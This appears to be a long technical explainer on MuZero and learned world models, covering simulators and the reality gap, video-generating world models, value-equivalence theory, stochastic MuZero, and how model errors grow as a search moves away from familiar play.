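In the last two programs, MuZero could plan perfectly within the game and still produce slow software, because the game's score was misleading. Replacing the world model with the exact rules would not have fixed this, since the search would still have optimized the same score. Exact rules for a simplified problem do not help much if the simplification leaves out what people care about.

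Robotics, which the 2020 announcement did mention, is closer to a problem with unknown rules. MuZero's successors have done well with simulated humanoid robots, but their training data came from a physics simulator, a source they would not have on real robots.

### Learning and testing without a simulator

A system with no simulator has to learn from real or recorded experience, and real experience is slow to collect. MuZero's Atari training would have taken more than ten years at the console's normal speed, but an emulator can run faster than the console, and researchers can run many copies at once. A physical robot can't train faster than real time, and every additional robot costs money. A system also makes many mistakes early in training, which are harmless in a video game but could injure someone on a road.

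Recordings are safer and often plentiful, but they show only what followed the actions someone took. Suppose a network learns to drive by copying recordings of human drivers, and its car then drifts half a metre to the left. Few of the recordings will show how to recover from there, so the network's next action is likely to be worse and take the car further off course. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, describes how such errors compound once a model leaves the situations that the human driver encountered. Recordings also contain few dangerous events. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), by a team at the Chinese electronics and car company Xiaomi, notes that collisions and emergency manoeuvres are rare in ordinary driving video.

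Without a simulator, engineers also have nowhere to test a system under the exact conditions it will face before people use it. DeepMind could measure AlphaZero's strength in a match because the rules of the game are the same everywhere. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a self-driving car would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can require new evidence. Road tests also expose other people to the failures that engineers are looking for. *Fail2Drive* (2026) runs its set of driving tests in a simulator for this reason, but does not argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

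Testing on recordings, known as open-loop testing, avoids the danger but leaves out the consequences of the system's own actions, because the next image comes from the recording whatever the car plans to do. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the car sees next. *LaWanle* cites evidence that the two kinds of test rank driving programs in different orders. Some open-loop scores, for example, reward a program for predicting that the car will continue its current motion, so it can score well without taking the surrounding traffic into account.

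Closed-loop tests require a simulator, which brings back the reality gap. Among the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76% tried to reduce the gap and 94% reported some measurement or validation. Only 61, about a quarter, reported more than one family of measures, such as how well the simulated sensors matched real ones and how the car behaved. Even a study that does so may not show which differences would change a test's result. More realistic images, for instance, do not guarantee that a car that passes in simulation will pass on the road.

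### Generated video as a simulator

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used neural networks that generate video as simulators for robots and cars. These networks learn from large amounts of video to generate the images that follow a given action. Unlike MuZero's latent states, the images can be viewed by people and used as camera input by other programs. In *WorldLens* (2025), a set of tests for driving world models, the driving program receives a generated image and outputs a control signal, the simulator updates the car's position, and the world model generates the next image from that position. The test ends when the car completes its route, hits something or leaves the road.

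DeepMind announced Genie 4, its latest model of this kind, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). It generates interactive scenes from a text description or an image. In an early robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon planned a task in several steps, and Genie 4 generated video of the robot carrying them out. DeepMind hopes to use such scenes to train and test AI agents. According to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*, the self-driving car company Waymo built a driving simulator on the previous version, Genie 3, in February 2026.

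Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists several limits that matter for such uses. Objects and details can change during a simulation, and interactions between several independent agents, which make up most of traffic, are still difficult to model. Genie 4 cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and it supports about a minute of continuous interaction. It also runs in real time, so one copy would need more than an hour to follow 800 possible futures for five seconds each, which is far too slow for a search like AlphaZero's. A video model of this kind is therefore more useful for training or testing a system than for planning each of its decisions.

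Choromanski and colleagues compared an earlier DeepMind video model, Veo 2, with real robots. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it could generate what all four cameras would show after a planned series of arm movements. The robot's policy, the network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, then acted inside the generated video for eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had completed its task. They tested eight versions of the policy this way and also ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

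In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. Engineers could therefore use it to choose the better of two policies, but not to estimate how often the chosen one would fail.

Choromanski and colleagues measured ranking errors by finding pairs of policies that the simulator put in the wrong order. For each policy, they took the largest real difference in success rate within any such pair that included it, or zero if there was none. They then averaged over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 40%. It has reversed the last two, which really differ by 10 percentage points, so the score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.07.

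They used the same score to test whether the model could predict how unfamiliar conditions would affect one policy. They edited the starting image to add a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small toy, a large toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and then built matching scenes in the real world. The model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the new object most. The ranking score was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though with so few conditions that correlation is only a rough guide. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), however, finds that the performance of generative world models often drops sharply in unfamiliar road conditions.

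Generated video is especially useful for finding dangerous behaviour, because nobody gets hurt in it. In one generated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. Choromanski and colleagues recreated these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour from the real robot. The video model also made mistakes. It once added a new object while the gripper was handling something else, and contact with small objects remained difficult to simulate. An engineer who sees a failure in the video therefore still has to check that the robot, not the video model, caused it.

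*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) measured whether a driving program makes the same decisions from simulated images as from real ones. It passed real camera frames through the simulation and compared the resulting plans with those from the original frames. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of frames. This is good evidence that the change in image quality has little effect on the program, but the comparison does not test whether the world model correctly predicts how other drivers will respond to the car.

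Collisions are harder for these models to learn because few appear in recordings. The Xiaomi team therefore added crashes and near misses from CARLA, a conventional, hand-written driving simulator. In some scenes they changed how the main car drove, and in others they added a second vehicle that drove badly. Another video model generated more hazards from 10,000 ordinary driving clips, and people checked the results. The finished model can show many more dangerous situations than its makers could safely record. But it can also learn CARLA's errors from the simulated crashes, and a test against ordinary driving would be unlikely to reveal them.

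## What must the learned model get right, and what may it ignore?

MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, values and policies, so it can be wrong about everything else and still lead to good decisions. A video model, by contrast, has to reproduce everything a camera would show, including details that don't affect the task. The theory of value equivalence defines which errors in MuZero's model don't harm its decisions. Those errors can still matter if people later want to use the system for something else.

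### Value equivalence

The theory compares models through a calculation that many planners repeat. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. The Bellman operator T_π turns v into a new function:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s,a) + γv(s′)].

Here E is the average over the actions a that π may take in state s and the states s′ that may follow. The new estimate for s is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted estimate for the next state. Repeating the calculation from any starting v makes the estimates converge to the true value of every state under π.

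A learned model predicts its own rewards and next states, so it has its own operator, T̃_π. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same results from the model as from the environment. Under the definition, the model can be wrong for any other policy or function.

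Adding policies or functions leaves fewer models that qualify. In an environment with ten states, four actions and known rewards, four sufficiently different policies and ten sufficiently different functions rule out every model except the true one. With smaller sets, many models qualify, and a designer can choose one that is easy to learn.

This freedom helps most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent training with maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. They limited the models' capacity and tested them on a four-room maze, a game of catch and a pole-balancing task. Value-equivalent training generally led to better policies, especially under the tightest limits. They also proved that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it ignores which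 predictions matter for planning.

A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, replaced the arbitrary functions with the values of the policies themselves. A model is proper value equivalent for Π if

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every π in Π and every state s,

where ṽ_π is the value of the policy according to the model. Many wrong models can meet this condition even when Π contains every possible policy. In the four-room maze, one such model made diagonal moves that the real maze does not allow. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

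Grimm and colleagues proved that the best policy in such a model is also the best in the real environment, provided that Π contains every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). Leaving out a single policy can break this guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model could give it a low value.

### How much MuZero's loss guarantees

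Grimm and colleagues also connected this theory to a simplified version of MuZero's loss. They left out the policy term, used plain squared errors, and treated the search's value estimates as equal to the network's:

l = Σₖ (zₜ₊ₖ − vₜᵏ)² + Σₖ (uₜ₊ₖ − rₜᵏ)².

If errors in the value estimates are not concentrated in rarely visited states, then for some constant C,

C · E[l] ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_πᴷ v_π‖².

The right-hand side measures how far the true values of π move when the model's operator is applied to them K times. It is zero when π has its true values under the model. A small loss therefore ensures that the model's values are nearly right for π, here the behaviour policy that produced the training data. In a game of chance, the same actions can lead to different results, so the loss cannot reach zero and the inequality guarantees less.

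This result covers one policy, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Both sides of the inequality also average over the states that π visits, so the model could be badly wrong in a state that π never reaches. A tree search is useful because it considers actions that the current policy would not take, and the theorem guarantees little about those. The 2020 paper had offered a more optimistic conjecture, that MuZero's varied action sequences and many outputs might roughly cover the policies and functions that planning needs.

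Grimm and colleagues stored past versions of MuZero's policy and trained the model to predict their values too, so that it would cover more policies. After 500 million frames of Atari play, this gave a small but significant improvement in the median score. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that MuZero can reach superhuman play even when its model's latent states are inaccurate.

### A door that never affects the reward

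Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for putting a parcel on a desk in the next room. As it enters the room, it can close the door behind it or leave it open. Neither choice takes extra time or affects any later reward. With γ = 0.9, whichever it chooses, the value is 0 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 before it goes through the door and 1 afterwards.

The state here has two parts: x, the position of the robot and the parcel, and y, whether the door is open. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the values of all policies in Π depend only on x, a proper value-equivalent model may predict anything about y. The condition holds for policies that act the same way whether the door is open or closed. The model may therefore represent both cases with the same latent state.

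Suppose the building's manager forbids leaving the door open. Once the two states have merged, no program that reads the latent state can tell them apart, so the search cannot check the new rule. A camera can show whether the door is open now, but the search needs to know whether it will be open after each imagined action. Adding a penalty for leaving the door open would change the values, and the model would need new training to predict them. A hand-written simulator that includes the door would track it whether or not the door affected the reward.

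MuZero's loss permits this merging but does not require it. A network may still record the door because nothing in training removed the information, but its designers would have to test whether it does.

### A gamble that looks safe

Action A gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, and action B always gives 0, so the expected reward is 0 for both. A deterministic model that predicts a reward of 0 after either action is therefore value equivalent, even though A never gives 0.

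The error is harmless if people care only about the average reward, but it can matter if they also want to avoid risk. Suppose they score each action by its average reward minus 0.01 times its variance. A has a variance of 100, so its true score is −1, against 0 for B. If they instead score each action by the average of its worst half of outcomes, A scores −10 and B scores 0. The model gives both actions 0 on either measure, so a planner that uses it may well choose A.

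Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that proper value equivalence guarantees the right policy only if the criterion depends only on the expected total reward. For many criteria that give little weight to the best outcomes, they also constructed problems where the planner loses at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible total reward, whatever state it starts from.

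Kastner and colleagues propose matching the whole distribution of total rewards instead of its average. A model that does this for every policy supports planning with any measure of risk, but it is impractical to learn because a distribution can take infinitely many forms. They also propose matching only a few chosen statistics, such as the mean and variance, which requires designers to decide which kinds of risk matter before they train the model.

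MuZero's Atari version predicts rewards as weights on a range of whole numbers, so it could learn to represent a gamble between two equally likely rewards by putting half the weight near each. The search, however, averages these weights into a single number before using them.

### When leaving out chance distorts the average

A model can also give wrong expected rewards if it leaves out a chance event that the program would see before its next action. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) includes MuZero's model among those at risk and gives an example. A program can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The best policy in the forest is to hug only the teddy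 bear, which averages 0.5, so the program should stay at home.

Suppose the model predicts a reward for "visit the forest, then hug" without representing which bear appeared. The training data come from a policy that makes the right choice in the forest 90% of the time, so 90% of the recorded hugs involve the teddy bear. The model learns an average reward of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−0.5) = 0.85 for this sequence, but hugging whichever bear appears would average 0.25. The planner chooses the forest because 0.85 is higher than the 0.6 for home.

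Rezende and colleagues ran this experiment, and the program did go to the forest, where it predicted a reward above 0.6 but earned less. They point out that a medical model could make the same mistake by learning that leaving hospital makes people healthy. Their alternative model first predicts the policy's intended action, which carries information about the bear. A program trained inside this model earned the best possible reward.

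### Stochastic MuZero

Stochastic MuZero, described in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), represents chance explicitly by dividing each step into an action and a chance outcome. The situation between them is called an afterstate. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved but before the other rolls the dice.

A new function, φ, computes the afterstate from the latent state and the action. Another, ψ, predicts the afterstate's value and the probability of each chance outcome. The dynamics function g then takes the afterstate and one outcome and returns the next latent state. The search tree alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. The search uses MuZero's usual score to choose an action at each decision node, and samples an outcome from the predicted probabilities at each chance node. In the bear example, the teddy and the grizzly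 could have separate branches, and the search could choose a different action for each.

The program learns without a list of possible outcomes. During training, an encoder network assigns one of 32 codes to what actually happened next. In Go, where nothing is random, the model learned to use a single code. In backgammon, it used 21, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

Stochastic MuZero matched the original MuZero in Go and did much better in 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. It averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, which *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes as comparable to other learning methods. In backgammon, it beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon with a much smaller search.

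Chance nodes can also represent events that are not random but the program cannot predict, such as an opponent's moves or the behavior of other drivers on a road. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) treated the opponent in chess as part of the environment, so each of the program's moves could have many possible results. Their stochastic model clearly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on recorded games.

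### Bias in the loss

Adding chance to the model creates a problem in MuZero's loss function. Suppose a state leads to a win worth 10 with 70% probability and a loss worth −10 with 30% probability, so its value is 4. Training draws an outcome from the model, independently of the real outcome, and squares the difference between the two outcomes' values. The table shows the average squared error for three possible models.

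| Model's prediction | Predicted value | Average squared error | Error minus the model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 70%, loss 30% (correct) | 4 | 168 | 84 |
| Always a win | 10 | 120 | 120 |
| Always one state worth 4 | 4 | 84 | 84 |

The correct model has the highest error because its random outcome often differs from the real one. If the network can represent only wins and losses, training will select the model that always predicts a win, which overestimates the value by 6. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions, so training favours models with too little randomness. Subtracting an estimate of this variance, as in the last column, removes the bias.

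The loss can also distort the values, even if the model is perfect. When the model samples a win but the real result is a loss, training pulls the value of a win down towards that of a loss. With enough examples, both values approach 4, and the search can no longer separate won positions from lost ones. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the values separately.

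Neither problem affects the original MuZero, because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under certain continuity conditions, there is a deterministic latent model that predicts the right expected value one step ahead, even in a random environment. The state worth 4 in the table is an example. They did not prove that training will find such a model, and the model would still not represent the separate possible outcomes. Stochastic MuZero kept the original form of the loss, but it takes its training outcomes from the real next observation, so the calculation in the table does not apply to it directly.

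In tests on simulated robots, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss for the humanoid but made less difference for the dog. A deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks, while stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator contained no randomness. One likely reason is that stochastic models make it harder for training to exploit a model's errors.

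### What is proved for linear systems

*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* proves that a method similar to MuZero's works in a simpler setting, though no comparable guarantee covers MuZero's full network and search. In that setting, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the program receives only noisy measurements. The cost is quadratic in the state and action.

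The method takes random actions, records the measurements and costs, and learns a latent state that predicts cumulative costs. It then computes the best controller for the learned model. With enough data, the controller's average cost is very likely to be close to the best possible, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of recorded steps.

The proof assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. The door breaks this assumption, so the theorem does not cover models that leave something out.

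The study also found that predicting costs one step ahead may not be enough. If the cost is the squared length of the latent state, rotating a state doesn't change its cost, so (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a cost of 25. The representation function and the dynamics function could then learn coordinates that are rotated relative to each other, and the planner could not safely feed a predicted state back into the model. The study's method adds a step to align the two sets of coordinates. MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead.

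Learning from costs also takes more data than learning from the measurements, as standard methods do, because a cost is a single number and each set of measurements contains many. The difference is larger when the system has many dimensions.

### Other training targets

The door shows how the choice of training target affects what a latent state has to record.

| Training target | Example | Must it record the door? | Main cost |
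|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, values and policies | MuZero | No | Learns little where rewards are rare |
| The next observation | PlaNet, Dreamer | Yes, if the door is visible | Spends capacity on irrelevant detail |
| The next latent state, as well as MuZero's targets | EfficientZero | No | Can conflict with accurate values |
| The action between two states | Inverse models | Yes, if closing it is a separate action | Leaves out what actions do not affect |

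Because PlaNet (2019) and its successors, the Dreamer programs, learn to reconstruct camera images, their latent states can support tasks and rules not anticipated during training. However, they must also learn to predict irrelevant details, such as a moving background. In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues could still cite weak Atari results against this approach, but DreamerV3 has since outperformed the original MuZero when data are limited.

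EfficientZero adds a loss term that trains the dynamics function to predict the representation function's encoding of the next observation, so it can learn before the program has found many rewards. Voelcker and colleagues found that a term of this kind was necessary for more than trivial performance on the humanoid tasks. But the representation function may itself leave out relevant details, such as a door. When the environment is random, the term also pulls the prediction towards the average of the possible next latent states. Unless value is a linear function of the latent state, the value of that average state generally differs from the average value of the possible states, so the added term can conflict with the value loss.

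Designers can also add a training target for a particular fact, as DeepMind's researchers did with frame size and quality in video compression. A robot's designers could train its network to predict whether the door will be open, but only if they thought of the door before training.

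## How accurate is the learned model away from familiar play?

MuZero learns its model from the games it plays, but its tree search must also evaluate actions MuZero rarely takes. The theory of value equivalence guarantees little about the model's accuracy for those actions. Experiments show that the model's errors grow as the search moves away from familiar play. MuZero still plays well, partly because the policy prior keeps the search close to the model's training data.

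### Searching for longer than in training

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the learned model by giving the search more time. A longer search can build a deeper tree, which applies the dynamics function more times in a row and so depends more on its accuracy. They compared fully trained versions of AlphaZero and MuZero in Go at different thinking times. Both had trained with 800 search passes per move, which take about 0.1 seconds. MuZero remained about as strong as AlphaZero at up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long. AlphaZero's positions stay exact at any depth, so it should have been stronger at longer thinking times if MuZero's errors had built up quickly.

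In Atari, where MuZero had trained with 50 passes, its average score rose only slightly as the number of passes increased to about 100, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. The search also had less room to improve play, because MuZero already played well with a single pass, when it just follows its policy network.

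These tests measured playing strength, not the accuracy of the model's predictions. Games between strong programs also mostly reach positions like those in MuZero's training. The Go result is therefore good evidence that the model supports long searches in familiar positions, but weak evidence that it does so in unusual ones.

### Errors on unlikely actions

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the learned model's predictions directly. They trained 30 copies of MuZero on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. None of the three tasks involved chance, so the researchers could compute the true result of any sequence of actions.

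For a sequence of h actions, they compared the discounted rewards from the real environment, r, with those that the dynamics function predicted, r̂:

error = | Σₖ₌₀ʰ⁻¹ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ₌₀ʰ⁻¹ γᵏr̂ₖ |.

In Cart Pole, for example, the reward is 1 for every step that the pole stays up. If the pole falls after three steps of an eight-action sequence, but the model predicts that it stays up for all eight, the error is 5 before discounting.

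Jinke He and colleagues first tested the model on actions chosen by the behaviour policy. Its errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length, a pattern called compounding error. The longest sequences they tested were 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout, the same lengths over which the model was unrolled in training. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

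They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. Cart Pole has two actions, which gives 2⁸ = 256 sequences from each state. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences the behaviour policy was less likely to choose. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the behaviour policy tried fewer alternatives.

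He and colleagues also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same program's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits what planning can discover, because if the model undervalues a better way of playing, a deeper search in the same model will not find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

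### Searching without the policy prior

To test how these errors affect decisions, He and colleagues replaced the value network in the search with random playouts inside the model. They ran this search with the learned model and with the exact one, trying each with MuZero's policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability.

Searching in the learned model with the uniform prior worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than searching in the exact model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Extra search passes quickly made up for the missing prior in the exact model, but not in the learned one.

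When MuZero's own prior guided the search, searching with the learned model outperformed the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations. Searching with the exact model allowed a much larger improvement. In Breakout, search with the learned model never beat the policy network.

Jinke He and colleagues argue that MuZero's policy prior keeps the search away from the learned model's worst errors. Training fits the prior to the behaviour policy, so it directs the search towards actions that are common in the training data, where the model is most accurate. In Cart Pole, early in training, they found smaller model errors along the paths searched with the prior than along those searched without it. The prior also saves time by pointing the search at promising moves, as it does in AlphaZero.

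This experiment tested the model under harder conditions than normal play. The playouts in Lunar Lander lasted up to 128 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only 10. Random playouts also contain many of the unlikely actions that the model predicts worst. MuZero's normal search, which uses the value network, did substantially better than the policy network in all three tasks. The size of the errors may differ in larger systems, because Cart Pole and Lunar Lander need only small networks and the Breakout programs trained on far less play than the original MuZero. The experiments still show that training with MuZero's loss does not guarantee a value-equivalent model.

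### When the right action is a rare one

The prior's protection has a cost when the best action is one that MuZero rarely takes. Suppose a familiar action has a prior of 0.98 and an average value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. An unfamiliar action has a prior of 0.02, and the search has not tried it yet, so its value starts at 0. If all of the first 49 passes took the familiar action, MuZero's formula gives

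familiar: 0.5 + 0.98 · (7 / 50) · 1.25 ≈ 0.67

unfamiliar: 0 + 0.02 · (7 / 1) · 1.25 ≈ 0.18.

If the familiar action keeps its average of 0.5, the search first tries the other action after about 480 passes. A search of 50 passes, as in Atari, would never try it, even if it were the only way to avoid a disaster. A search of 800 passes would try it, but would estimate its value using a part of the model that had little training data. Flattening the prior makes the search try such actions sooner, but also makes it rely more on the model's least accurate predictions.

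He et al. took all their test states from MuZero's own play, so they tested the model on unusual actions only in familiar situations. Unfamiliar situations could be worse, because the prior is then also a guess based on other situations and may no longer favour actions whose results the model can predict.

### How much planning adds

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, help explain how MuZero can succeed with a model that is accurate for only a few steps. They switched off different uses of the search on eight tasks: two Atari games, Minipacman (a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small 9 × 9 board, and three simulated control tasks. In the table, 0% is an untrained network's score and 100% is the full program's.

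| What MuZero used the full search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets for the policy | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it produced better targets and better games to learn from. After training, search improved performance much only in Go and Acrobot, a control task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. Search trees only two steps deep were enough to learn a reasonably good policy even in Sokoban and Go, so the model's errors many steps ahead could often do little harm.

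Hamrick and colleagues gave trained programs up to 625 search passes per decision. At 625 passes, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal search, possibly because of compounding error. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised scores by only about 2 points over the normal search. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search information a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

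The value network can also cause failures. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the prior, scores fell sharply even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five passes evaluate each action once, and the program takes the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy network without any search, probably because the value network makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely takes. AlphaZero also learns its values, so exact rules alone would not make an unguided search reliable.

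### New mazes and levels

Hamrick and colleagues trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 passes, and longer searches reduced them sharply. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, especially for programs that had seen few mazes, and scores did not start to fall until 3,125 passes. But even with the exact simulator, the programs scored far below what they would have scored if trained on the new mazes, because their policies and values had not adapted.

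MuZero does better on new levels when it trains on more varied levels and has more to predict. Anand, Walker and colleagues (*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, 2021) trained it on 500 program-generated levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, then tested it on new levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a similar program without a model scored 0.36. Learning a model but not searching with it gave 0.45, and the full MuZero scored 0.50. Adding a loss for predicting future latent states raised this to 0.64. The extra loss hardly helped when there were only 10 training levels. Extra losses also did not help with new tasks that had different rewards. These programs used the same network design as MuZero's Atari version, so they are better evidence about larger systems than the Cart Pole results.

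EfficientZero's similar loss matters even more when data are scarce. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that removing it cut the mean Atari 100k score from 194% to 88%. They also trained a separate network to turn latent states back into screen images. Without the loss, the network could reconstruct the images from current states but not from predicted ones, which fits the finding in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that latent states can be inaccurate.

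Ye and colleagues reduced a second source of compounding error by changing how the model predicts rewards. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to predict at which step the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward up to each step instead of each reward separately. On Pong data held out from training, this gave much smaller errors after five unrolled steps. The experiments by He and colleagues did not include programs with such additions. The team suggests that richer training targets may help a model generalise when data are limited.

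Larger networks may also help. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), one language model serves as the world model, policy and value function. It can play complete games without an outside engine to list the legal moves, and it plays better with more planning. Like MuZero's result in Go, this suggests that a sufficiently large network can learn a board game's rules well enough for long searches. Board games are a favourable case, though, because their rules never change and a program can generate as many training positions as needed.

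### When a longer search makes plans worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested three newer world models in which no policy prior guides the search. These models predict the features of future camera images instead of values. The usual planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to a goal image. It then samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process 30 times.

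In one task, the program has to move through a door to a goal in another room. The plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds of search, but in only 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Over the first 30 rounds, the model predicted that the plans were getting closer to the goal. A plan can have a good predicted result because it is good or because the model's prediction is wrong. A longer search finds more plans of both kinds, and eventually the planner was choosing mostly between plans with wrong predictions.

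Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them. The model's own predictions were not a reliable way to identify the bad plans, because the predicted final state usually looked like an ordinary image from the training data.

In the door task, the cause was a mistake in the data. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, yet the model's error on its validation data looked normal. Correcting the positions and training the model further raised success from 39% to 82%. Tian and colleagues also raised success to 76% without changing the model. The models predict one state for every block of five actions, and in tasks like this one, two successive states determine only the sum of the actions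 between them. The researchers trained a small network to recover this sum from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not add up to it. The penalty brought no significant gain for the six planners that rarely lost a solution.

Some failures in these systems come from the search rather than the learned model. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept three learned models fixed and changed only the search. Actions within a block of five are usually similar in the training data, but the standard planner samples each one independently. Repeating one action throughout each block reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials. Yin and colleagues therefore attribute at least 55% of the original failures to the search.

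This figure is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, because it includes every failure that a different planner could avoid, even those in which the plan exploited the model's errors. However, there is other evidence that the search itself often limits performance. *IMWM* (2026) reports that replacing the learned model with the true dynamics barely improved planning.

Replanning after new observations can limit the damage from a bad plan. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that planning only once lowered success in every setting tested when each search was kept the same size. But replanning also adds more search in total. When the total was held equal on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 trials, compared with 52 for replanning. MuZero starts a new search at every decision, from a latent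 state based on its latest observations, so prediction errors from one search do not carry over to the next, though this does not help if the first action is irreversible.

### Search that tracks its own uncertainty

A planner could also avoid the model's errors by estimating where they are likely. Uncertainty that comes from having too little training data is called epistemic, and unlike the uncertainty of a dice roll, more data can reduce it. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extended the search of AlphaZero and MuZero to carry an estimate of this uncertainty alongside each value. When a search pass ends n steps below a node, the variance of its result is

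Var(G) = Σⱼ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ γ²ʲVar(rⱼ) + γ²ⁿVar(v),

if the errors in the predicted rewards r and the final value v are independent. The search averages the square roots of these variances over all passes through an action to get its uncertainty σ. It then replaces Q in the selection formula with

Q + βσ.

Suppose action A has a value of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3, and action B has a value of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With β = 1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.55, so the search favours A, the unfamiliar action, to learn about it. With β = −1, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.45, so it favours B, the safer action.

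Oren and colleagues estimated uncertainty from how often the program had met a situation, or from a network whose errors are larger on new inputs. They tested positive values of β, which encourage exploration. In Deep Sea, a grid where a single sequence of left and right moves leads to the main reward, their version of MuZero found rewards that the original practically could not. They did not test the negative values they proposed for cautious planning, so their results do not show whether the method would make MuZero safer in rare situations. The tests were also small compared with Go or Atari.

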